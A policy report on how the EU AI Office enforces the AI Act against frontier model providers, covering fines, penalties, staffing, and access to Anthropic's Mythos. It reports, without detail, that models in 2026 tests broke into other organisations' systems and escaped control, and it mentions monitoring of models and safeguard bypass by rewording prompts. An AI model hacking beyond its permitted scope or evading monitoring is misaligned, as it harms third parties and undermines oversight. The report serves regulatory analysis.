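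The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving these findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest in full if they agree not to share it with their client. This lets the Commission compare one developer's safety tests with a rival's and still give the accused company a fair chance to answer. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

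The Commission has no deadline for deciding a case, but it must impose any fine within five years of the breach, or of the end of the breach if it was a continuing one. Any request for information, demand for access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten. If a breach ended in January 2027 and the AI Office asked about it in 2030, for example, the Commission could fine the company until 2035. A company cannot avoid a fine by retiring the model, and the AI Office can talk to the company first without losing the right to punish it.

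If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if the provider misled it, the measures it requested do not work, or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did at least one of four things:

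- It infringed the Act's rules for models.
- It failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It failed to take a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93.
- It denied the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a lower ceiling, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that refuse information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier. The figures match Article 99(5), which covers false or incomplete information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products (reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A model provider that hides a document from the Commission faces the same 3 per cent ceiling as one that neglects a systemic risk, which strengthens Righini's point that obstruction is "finable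 on its own".

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any binding commitments and any undertakings in a code of practice. A signatory that made an honest attempt to follow the Code could therefore argue for a smaller fine.

### What the Commission has against platforms but not against model providers

The Commission enforces several other laws against large technology companies, and most give it stronger powers than the AI Act does. In the table below, the columns for models and AI systems both come from the AI Act.

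| | General-purpose models | AI systems built on the provider's own model | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximum fine (share of worldwide turnover) | 3% | 3%, or 7% for banned practices | 6% | 10% |
| Maximum fine for misleading answers | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Periodic penalty payments | None | Up to 5% of daily turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover | Up to 5% of daily turnover |
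| On-site inspections | None | Yes, at premises in the EU | Yes | Yes |

The lower ceiling is the most obvious difference, but the lack of periodic penalties, which are charged daily until a company complies, may matter more. Prighter's *Article 76 Periodic penalty payments* gives the Digital Services Act's version, and Prighter's *Article 31 Periodic penalty payments* gives the nearly identical version in the Digital Markets Act. At 5 per cent of daily turnover, the charges would equal a fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover after 219 days and would keep growing.

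No provision gives the Commission the power to impose periodic penalties on a model provider, even though Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it fixes a "fine or periodic penalty payment" and the Implementing Regulation sets time limits for both. If a developer refused to hand over its weights, the Commission would have to open proceedings, hear the company and impose a single fine. It could then ask again and, if the developer refused again, start another case.

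Articles 88 to 94 don't give the Commission the right to search a company's offices either. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* shows that the Commission has that right under the Digital Markets Act. It also has it under the Digital Services Act, where the law firm Freshfields lists interviews and interim measures among its other powers. McNeil's remark that the Commission may interview staff matches the AI Act's rules on AI systems, which let inspectors question employees on site, but the articles on models contain no such power. Without inspections, the AI Office depends on the company to find and hand over internal emails and abandoned test results.

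The Digital Omnibus offers a partial way round this. Since July 2026 the AI Office has been able to inspect companies whose AI systems run on their own models. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the draft version of these powers to those in competition law. If the AI Office suspected that ChatGPT broke the rules for AI systems, it could enter OpenAI's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. It may use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which seems wide enough to include the duties on models. A company would surely object if the AI Office used an inspection about a chatbot to collect evidence about dangerous capabilities. The AI Office can also only enter premises in the EU, and most of the relevant researchers work in California.

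In one respect, the Commission has more power over model providers than over platforms. It can fine model providers up to 3 per cent for misleading answers, compared with 1 per cent under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

### What the fine is worth to a company

Whether losing 11 days' turnover is enough to change a company's behaviour depends on how likely the fine is, when it would come, and how much of the company's business is AI.

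Alphabet reported revenue of about $400 billion for 2025, or roughly €350 billion. The table uses assumed revenues of €12 billion for OpenAI and €4 billion for Anthropic. It applies the earlier formula, with *p* as the overall probability of a fine and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. It leaves out the company's other losses, *L*.

| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | €10.5 billion | €360 million | €120 million |
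| Expected maximum fine if *p* is 50%, after 2 years | €4.3 billion | €149 million | €50 million |
| Expected maximum fine if *p* is 20%, after 3 years | €1.6 billion | €54 million | €18 million |
| Expected maximum fine if *p* is 5%, after 5 years | €326 million | €11 million | €3.7 million |

Suppose keeping the documents and answering the AI Office takes 40 specialists at €500,000 each, or €20 million a year. In the middle case, Alphabet and OpenAI would save money by employing them, and Anthropic would roughly break even. If the probability of a fine were 5 per cent, the fine alone would not give OpenAI or Anthropic a reason to employ them.

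Holding back a model is more expensive. If a month's delay loses a tenth of a month's turnover, as in the earlier example, it would cost OpenAI €100 million. The expected fine exceeds this only in the most favourable case. If the fine came three years later, *p* would have to be at least 37 per cent for the fine alone to justify the delay. The threshold is the same for Anthropic because both the fine and the loss are proportional to turnover.

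Alphabet is different because most of its revenue comes from advertising, which also counts towards the maximum fine. If delaying a Gemini model by a month cost the company €200 million, even the 5 per cent case would justify the wait. The same should hold for Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The 3 per cent ceiling is therefore a far stronger deterrent for a conglomerate with a modest AI business than for a company that earns its revenue from models, although both could release equally dangerous models.

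These sums probably overstate the threat, because the Commission rarely imposes the maximum. Mayer Brown's *The EU Digital Markets Act Two Years On* (2025) describes the first fines under that law as well below its 10 per cent ceiling, although the firm expects later ones to be much higher. If the Commission fined OpenAI a tenth of the maximum, the middle case would be worth about €5 million, less than the assumed cost of the compliance team.

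For a growing company, however, a slow case raises the maximum fine. Article 101 uses the turnover of the "preceding financial year", which in EU competition cases means the year before the decision, not the year of the breach. If OpenAI's turnover doubled every year, the maximum fine would be eight times as high after three years. The middle case would then be worth €433 million today instead of €54 million, and would easily justify a month's delay.

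The Commission and a developer may also dispute whose turnover counts. Article 99, on AI systems, refers to the turnover of the "undertaking", which in competition law can cover a whole corporate group, but Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover. A developer that belongs to a larger group could argue that the Commission should count only the turnover of the subsidiary that released the model.

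### Taking a model off the market

For OpenAI or Anthropic, losing access to the EU would be worse than any fine. If a developer earned a quarter of its turnover there and a withdrawal stopped all those sales, the lost sales would equal the maximum fine after 44 days and be more than eight times as large after a year. The losses would also begin at once, whereas litigation could delay a fine for years, and some customers would not return after moving to a competitor.

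Withdrawing a model would usually cost the company less than losing all its European sales, because the Commission would act against a particular model and the provider could offer an older one in its place. The provider would lose only the customers who found the older model inadequate. For Alphabet, the fine may well be the greater threat. If withdrawing a Gemini model cost it €3 billion a year in European sales, the ban would have to last three and a half years for the lost sales to match the maximum fine.

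European users would bear much of the cost. Companies that had built the model into their products would have to choose another, rewrite their prompts for it and test everything again. If 20,000 companies each spent €25,000 on this, the total would be €500 million, more than the maximum fine for OpenAI in the example. These figures are invented, but costs on this scale would make the Commission hesitate. Some users would have no adequate replacement, particularly security teams that need the strongest available model to find flaws before attackers do. They would lose access much as foreign users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but this time the Commission would have made the decision.

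How much users would suffer from a model's withdrawal depends on the alternatives. If competitors sell models of similar quality, users can switch fairly easily and the developer loses them for good, so the Commission's threat of withdrawal is fairly credible. If one model is far ahead of the rest, the threat is weaker, because users would lose the most and the developer could expect them back. The leading model is also the most likely to have new dangerous capabilities.

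The Commission can also restrict a model without withdrawing it. It could request that a provider switch off one capability in the EU, or offer the model only to vetted customers. It could also try to keep a new model off the market until the provider had dealt with a specific risk. This is probably the most credible form of market restriction, because nobody in Europe would yet depend on the model, while the developer would lose its launch sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. However, the AI Act does not require approval before release, so the AI Office would have to learn of the risk early enough to act. It should at least know from the provider's notification that such a model is coming.

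### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge any of these decisions before the General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101, the EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. In most other matters, they can only uphold or annul a Commission decision. They have seldom increased a fine, so a company that appeals usually risks little more than its legal costs and interest.

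The EU courts traditionally give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete. A case about inadequate safety testing will be easier to defend if the AI Office has tested the model itself, because the judges will then have test results as well as the company's documents and an official's opinion of them. Negligence may be harder to prove in the first cases, because a provider can plausibly argue that nobody knew what the Act required.

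An appeal delays payment of a fine more than it delays withdrawal of a model. A company that contests a fine can normally provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, and owes interest if it loses. An order to withdraw a model stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the company must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Judges do not usually count lost revenue as irreparable, so a developer would have to argue that it would permanently lose its place in the European market.

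The limitation period stops running while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts, and the ten-year limit is extended by the same amount of time. A company therefore cannot escape a fine by keeping the Commission in court until the deadline passes.

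## Staff and technical expertise in Brussels and the member states

The Commission may demand a model's weights, but someone in Brussels must then test the model and interpret the results. About 70 of the AI Office's staff work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. The companies they supervise employ thousands of people and pay their best researchers far more than any EU official earns.

### How many people enforce the Act

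In late July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in the AI Regulation and Compliance unit and 38 in the AI Safety unit. Other counts from that summer differ slightly, which ordinary turnover could explain. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave 71 for the two units together, and The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* gave 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cited a parliamentary answer by Virkkunen that put the AI Safety unit at more than 40. Touzet's figure of about 35 enforcement staff is close to the size of one unit, so it probably leaves out the other. The European Commission's page gives an older total of "more than 125" staff.

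The AI Safety unit examines how developers of the most advanced models manage dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The Regulation and Compliance unit appears to have a wider job that includes the Act's rules for AI products, so its 34 people cannot all work on models. In an investigation, lawyers and technical specialists form a joint case team.

The AI Office has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. The original plan was for 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked for the Commission, with hiring over 2024 and 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, counted only about 85 staff in December 2024, about 30 of them implementing the Act, and wanted more than 200 on that task within a year. By autumn 2025 the total had passed 125 and the Office planned to recruit another 35 people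 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. About ten months later, the staff had grown by only about 20.

However, most of the growth has gone to enforcement. If Voss's 30 people are roughly comparable to the 72 in the two units, enforcement staff have more than doubled since the end of 2024, and about 40 of the 60 people the AI Office has added went to enforcement.

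### The posts planned for 2027

By the end of July 2026 the Commission had proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote as if these people were already joining, but the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Commission started looking for candidates anyway, with a call for about 40 contract agents that closed on 8 September and probably covers the same posts. It sought technology specialists, lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment if the money does not come.

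Successful candidates will get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Even six years is short for this work, since the Commission can sometimes fine a company up to ten years after a breach. A specialist who has spent two years learning how one developer tests its models may leave for a better-paid job before the case ends.

The new staff may not relieve the existing shortage either, because at least some of them will do work that the AI Office did not have in 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, reported a plan to hire 53 people because the AI Office was about to take over supervision from the member states and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI products under supervision. The 53 and 38 figures need not conflict, because the Commission often fills some of the posts it needs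 by moving existing staff.

On 18 May 2026 five members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the growth of the AI Office's resources "does not appear aligned with the scale and complexity of its foreseen tasks", The Next Web reports. The five were Brando Benifei (who leads Parliament's work on AI), Sergey Lagodinsky, Kim van Sparrentak, Kristian Vigenin and Voss. They come from three political groups, including von der Leyen's. Parliament decides the EU's annual budget together with the member states, so its members can also address the shortage through the budget.

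Christoph cites Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030. If all 40 contract agents arrive in 2027, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people and will need to add 17 a year to reach 160 on time. The real gap is wider, because Pour Demain meant 160 people for general-purpose models alone.

Closing the staffing gap would cost little compared with the fines in these cases. If each extra person costs €150,000 a year, including office space and computing, ninety more would cost €13.5 million a year, about 1.5 per cent of the €890 million that the Commission fined Google in July 2026. But fines go into the general EU budget, so the department that prepared the case cannot use them to hire staff for the next one.

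### Hiring people who understand frontier models

Judging an AI company's safety report takes experience of training or testing frontier models. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the Centre for Future Generations, calls talent the "number one bottleneck" for an institution like the AI Office. It notes that the British and American AI safety institutes made hiring people from frontier companies one of their performance targets.

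The AI Office has managed to hire a few such people. Transformer names Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Virkkunen, most of the AI Safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise is well suited to the hacking incidents of 2026 but helps little in judging whether a model could guide someone through making a pathogen. The Commission seems aware of this, since its call also covers specialists in biological and chemical risks, loss of control and manipulation.

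Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting technical staff. The AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales leave the Commission little room to attract people from industry.

The hiring rules further reduce the number of eligible candidates. Contract agents must be EU citizens, pass a selection test and know two official EU languages. The citizenship requirement excludes the many American, British, Chinese and Indian researchers in the field. There is also informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the remaining pool of European experts was very small and that many of them had moved to the United States or preferred London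 or Paris to Brussels. Hiring takes months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while waiting.

Even senior posts stayed empty for a long time. In autumn 2025 the AI Safety unit had no head, and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed in December 2024. Politis reported in summer 2026 that the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on proving mathematically that systems behave as they should.

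Britain has had more success in recruiting, which suggests that the pay gap with industry is not decisive. Its AI Security Institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. It could not match their former employers' pay, but it could pay more than normal civil service salaries, hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and avoid much of the usual bureaucracy. The Commission could make similar exceptions, which would cost less than competing with OpenAI on salary.

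### Borrowing expertise

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office access to people it could not employ. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members shortly before enforcement began, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported on 2 June. They serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most are academics. The Commission allowed at most three nationals of any one country. Thirteen members come from outside the EU, including the Canadian Yoshua Bengio, two Americans, two Britons and a Chinese researcher. Two members, Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, co-founded Apollo Research and FAR.AI respectively, which both test frontier models.

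The Panel can advise the AI Office but can do little of its work. If each member gave ten days a year, together they would equal three full-time staff, and national authorities can ask for some of that time. The Panel is most useful for telling the AI Office which risks deserve attention and whether a test measures what a company says it measures. It met on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. A small office most needs outside advice on these subjects, though a meeting does not have the legal effect of a qualified alert.

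A developer might object to some of these experts. Bengio, for instance, signed July's open letter urging the Commission to use its powers. The rules on evaluators make it difficult to block an appointment on such grounds, but a developer could still argue in court that an expert who had campaigned for enforcement was not impartial. The AI Office could avoid the argument by using other members for the testing.

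The AI Office can supplement its staff with contractors. In 2025, The EU AI Act Newsletter covered its tender for outside help with AI safety, worth about €9 million. If a specialist costs €1,000 a day, that would buy 9,000 days of work, slightly more than the whole AI Safety unit does in a year. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission's digital department. But the AI Office needs its own staff to decide what the contractors should look for, notice when a result makes no sense, and defend the findings before the EU courts.

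### The UK institute and the team for the Digital Services Act

In August 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The AI Office's safety unit is less than half the size of that technical staff. The British institute also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Centre for Future Generations figures published in Transformer. The institute has no law to enforce, so all its staff can concentrate on advanced AI.

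The comparison is also limited because the institute cannot fine anyone and companies let it test their models voluntarily. Britain and the EU would both gain from working together, since Britain has more testers and the EU has more enforcement power. They already belong to the same international network on AI measurement and evaluation, whose members, Christoph writes, are developing shared testing methods and documentation standards. Uuk reports that Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Shared methods would save the AI Office a good deal of work, but individual test results may be harder to share, because a company that cooperates voluntarily with the British institute could stop if its results ended up in an AI Office case file.

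The Commission's Digital Services Act team has an advantage over the AI Office because the companies it supervises pay for it. According to a document from the Council of the EU, the Commission must charge each of the largest platforms and search engines an annual supervisory fee, and must report every year on the fees and its costs. The AI Act contains no such fee, so the AI Office competes for money with everything else in the EU budget. One difficulty with copying this arrangement is that the Digital Services Act caps the fee at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide net income, so a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however much supervision it needed.

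The AI Office is not obviously worse staffed, relative to the number of companies it oversees, than the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. That team had well over 100 people by early 2025 for about 25 platforms and search engines, or four to five for each. The AI Office's two enforcement units have six people for each of the dozen or so developers of the most capable models. But platforms change more slowly than models, and the Digital Services Act team started with more experience.

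### How much the present team can cover

The 38 people in the AI Safety unit could thoroughly test roughly 12 models a year. Suppose that 30 of them supervise developers directly and that each works 200 days a year, which gives 6,000 days. If half of this time goes on reading documents, following up incidents and talking to companies, 3,000 days remain for testing. A thorough test covers four kinds of risk, and three specialists each spend 20 days per risk, so one model takes 240 days of work.

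Suppose also that 12 developers have models with systemic risk and that each releases four major models a year, or 48 in total. The second column gives the figures if half of the 40 contract agents join the unit.

| | AI Safety unit now | With 20 more people |
|---|---|---|
| Days available for testing each year | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Models it can test thoroughly | 12 | 20 |
| Share of all 48 releases | 25% | 42% |
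| Share of the 20 releases by the five leading developers | 60% | 100% |
| Models it can test while fighting two large cases | 7 | 15 |

The last row assumes that each large case occupies three of the unit's specialists for a year. With the present staff, two such cases would cut testing by about 40 per cent. A developer that contests every point therefore also protects its competitors, because the AI Office has less time to examine them. This is one reason why adding 20 people would make more difference than it might seem.

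These inputs are assumptions, and the 240-day estimate could be far too high. AI agents can now do much of the routine work of software testing, and the AI Office could use them to run many more tests with the same staff. The Office would then depend partly on products from the companies it supervises, and people would still have to check surprising results.

### The case for a small team

Touzet advises the AI Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, which suggests that it may not need a large staff. The law also puts much of the work on providers, which must test their own models and document the results. The office's main task is to check that work, and it can choose what to examine. Tax authorities also audit only some returns, and most people still declare their income. Despite its small staff, the office sent its first formal requests three weeks after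 its powers began, as Mätzler reported.

The estimate above supports this argument up to a point. If the AI Office tested a quarter of all releases, chosen at random, a developer with four releases a year would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one test in a year and a 90 per cent chance over two years. A company that habitually neglected safety could not expect to avoid testing for long. However, if it neglected safety on one model to beat a competitor to market, that model would have only a 25 per cent chance of being tested.

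A team with one or two specialists in a field may test a model and still miss what a larger team would find. If one of them resigns, the AI Office may have nobody to judge risks in that field for months. The small number of relevant companies does not reduce the range of expertise the Office needs, because each company can produce evidence on biology, hacking, manipulation and the inner workings of its models.

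A team of about this size could probably deter five or six leading developers from persistently neglecting their obligations if it kept its specialists and had few other duties, but the second condition is already in doubt.

### The work that the Digital Omnibus moved to Brussels

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). It made the AI Office responsible for many more products six days before the office could start enforcing the rules for models. According to a Council of the EU document, the change as proposed would bring "a large number of AI systems" under the office's supervision. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app are two of these systems. The AI Office must also set up an EU-level sandbox from 2028.

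Marcelin notes that researchers had warned of uneven enforcement under the Act's mostly decentralised design. Moving supervision of the biggest products to Brussels reduces that risk, and one supervisor can now examine a model together with the chatbot built on it. The member states tightened the conditions during the negotiations, and Agence Europe described their second compromise as balancing European autonomy against national safeguards.

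But the new work could easily crowd out the old. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. If a model provider's own chatbot produces them, the case belongs to the AI Office. These cases will involve identifiable victims, clear evidence and strong public pressure to act quickly. Inadequate testing for loss of control doesn't create that pressure, at least until something goes wrong. With only 34 people in the Regulation and Compliance unit, a few urgent cases about chatbots could delay legal work on the models themselves.

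The Commission's Digital Services Act team could take on some of the AI Office's work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law, so the team and the AI Office now both supervise OpenAI. Lena-Maria Böswald of Interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments and develop a shared list of risks. She regards the Digital Services Act as the main law for harms from ChatGPT's design and use, including harms to minors and elections. If the Digital Services Act team dealt with these, the AI Office would have more time for dangers in the model itself.

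### National authorities

Member states still supervise other companies' products, such as a bank's chatbot based on Claude or a start-up's recruitment tool based on GPT-5. Besides its market surveillance authority, each state needs a notifying authority. Marcelin explains that this authority appoints and monitors the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. Separate authorities may check systems used by banks or the police.

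The states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025. Seven months later, only eight of the 27 appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points. In August 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, still cited that count and described national preparations as lagging. The list is an imperfect measure because a state may have chosen an authority without notifying the Commission, and an authority on the list may have hardly any staff. Some of the delay may be harmless, since most rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, but the bans and the transparency rules already apply.

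Weak national authorities hinder enforcement against frontier developers less than a weak AI Office does, because only the Commission can fine those developers under Chapter V. But they also leave the AI Office with fewer leads. A national authority investigating a faulty recruitment tool, for example, may discover that the model's developer gave the tool's maker false information about the model. If the authority has no staff who can tell the tool's faults from the model's, it is likely to blame the tool's maker and not alert the AI Office.

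Ireland's readiness matters more than the average across member states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have important European offices in Dublin, so an inspection of one of their AI products would probably take place there, and the AI Office would need Irish authorities to work with. A well-staffed authority in Dublin would help more in such a case than having a contact point in each of the 27 member states.

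## Access to models and to information about them

Most of what the AI Office's specialists need to see is on the developers' own servers. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but its answers reveal little about how the company trained it, how it performed in unpublished tests or what its successor is already doing inside the company. For these facts, the AI Office depends on the provider's account unless it can examine the model directly or find someone else who knows.

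### What the AI Office needs to know

| Fact | What the provider supplies | Who else might know |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | A declared total | Cloud companies, chip suppliers, outside analysts |
| Test results | Scores and a description of the method | External evaluators, anyone with enough access to repeat the tests |
| Security | A description of the safeguards | Staff, security contractors, successful attackers |
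| Internal use before release | Its own description of that use | Staff |
| Incidents | A report after the event | Victims, staff, journalists |

Training computation matters mainly near the threshold of 10^25 operations, because it helps determine whether a model's developer has the extra duties. A developer whose model used ten times that amount has the same duties whether it declares the true figure or half of it. For the leading developers, test results matter much more, since they are the main evidence of what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. But a low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, or that the testers gave it poor tools and too few attempts.

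Outsiders see the least when a developer uses a model internally. A developer can have a new model write code or do research for months before any customer sees it, and thieves could steal it during that time. The developer must notify the Commission that it is building such a model. However, a recital in the AI Act suggests that purely internal use does not count as placing the model on the market, so the AI Office may know that a model exists without having a clear right to supervise its use.

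The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that signatories of the Code of Practice also have to use qualified external evaluators and pass any available reports to the AI Office. These reports give the Office a second opinion, but the evaluators depend on the provider for access and often for their fee. The Commission also notes that most of the leading evaluators are based outside the EU.

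### The negotiations over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but gave a preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The preview programme, Project Glasswing, let these organisations repair important software before similar models became widely available. No EU body had access. The first users were mainly American, including government agencies, companies and several banks, but the UK's AI Security Institute could also test the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

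Anthropic had met EU officials four or five times by mid-May without offering access, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a European Parliament committee that the talks had not led to access. She still spoke of her office's "analysis of the model", which presumably relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had disclosed. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. That month, thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to be given access.

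George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer access to a new OpenAI model with similar abilities. He said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. LaCasse interprets such offers as an attempt by competitors to present themselves as alternatives to Anthropic. Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

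Anthropic made its own offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the company invited the Commission to arrange access for ENISA, on condition that the EU first set up adequate security safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The same day, in Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic* (2026), the Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings about possible access. The two sides still had to agree terms, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see when European bodies used Mythos.

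On 12 June Anthropic suspended its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after an order from the US Department of Commerce, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, even Anthropic's own employees abroad. Some early testers, including the security company Dragos, kept access to the older preview. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that ENISA had been cut off. However, an ENISA official had said earlier that month that the agency did not yet have active access, so it lost only the prospect of access.

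Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June. In *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) expected Anthropic to reactivate both models for their respective users. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved American organisations. ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, five months after the original announcement. But it had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

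### Who received access, and on what terms

Regnier's announcement on 10 September concerned ENISA, not the AI Office. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) quotes him saying the agency was already testing Mythos 5 and had previously received OpenAI's latest models. The terms limit ENISA to defensive use and exclude the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, and a version with strong safeguards may refuse requests that another would carry out.

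ENISA cannot enforce Chapter V and received the model through a voluntary programme for defenders, although The Next Web presented the tests as one of the first examples of oversight under the AI Act. A defender wants to know whether Mythos can find and help repair flaws in a hospital's network, whereas the AI Office would need to know how much the model could help an attacker, whether its safeguards would withstand determined misuse, and whether Anthropic had predicted both in its risk assessment.

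ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, are preparing a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The Commission says the platform is not meant to check models for compliance with the AI Act, but ENISA's results could still prompt the AI Office to investigate. If ENISA found that Mythos would attack a power grid after a simple rewording of the prompt, for example, the AI Office would have good reason to ask Anthropic how it had tested the safeguards.

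### What the Mythos episode does and does not prove

The AI Office had no power to examine a model until 2 August. Before then, the Commission could only ask, and Anthropic could refuse or delay without risking a fine. The episode is therefore good evidence that informal requests can take months, but not that a formal demand would fail.

It doesn't prove that the threat of compulsion worked either. Anthropic may well have preferred to agree terms while it still had a choice, since it made its offer two months before the powers began and Regnier had already mentioned them in public. But members of the European Parliament were also pressing Anthropic, and OpenAI was winning goodwill in Brussels. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

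Anthropic caused only part of the delay. The EU also had to arrange secure access, and the American order interrupted the process. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping a model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities out of poorly protected systems. The AI Office will face the same objection if it ever demands a frontier model's weights, so it needs secure facilities first.

The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos, though it had no power to compel access. Its expertise probably helped, since developers learn more from skilled testers. But voluntary access can lapse. An insider told Techzine that the British institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either.

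The June order also exposed a problem that a legal power to demand access would not have solved. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos that month under the AI Act, Anthropic would have had to disobey one government or the other. If fined for refusing, Anthropic could have argued that American law left it no choice. Even if the EU courts rejected that defence, the fine would not have given the AI Office access to the model.

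A limited release also raises the question of whether the AI Act applies. Sioli hoped that Anthropic would honour the Code if it later released Mythos to the general public. The Act can apply before then, because supplying a model to just a few European customers may count as placing it on the EU market. But if a developer kept a model out of Europe altogether, it could argue that the AI Office had no right to test it. People elsewhere could still use the model to attack Europeans.

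### How Brussels learned of the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Benifei told The Next Web about the OpenAI incident, "we learned of it from a corporate blog." A Commission official gave a different account on 31 July, saying that both companies had informed the Commission "bilaterally before they become public" (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Foo).

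Both accounts could be true. Benifei sits in the European Parliament, and a company that reports to the AI Office has no duty to inform members of Parliament. If he meant all of Brussels, the official contradicts him, and the official was in a better position to know what the companies had told the Commission. But the official was anonymous and spoke two days before the new powers began, when the Commission had good reason to appear well informed. The official also did not say how much notice the companies gave. A call an hour before publication would be consistent with the official's statement, but would have left the AI Office little time to act.

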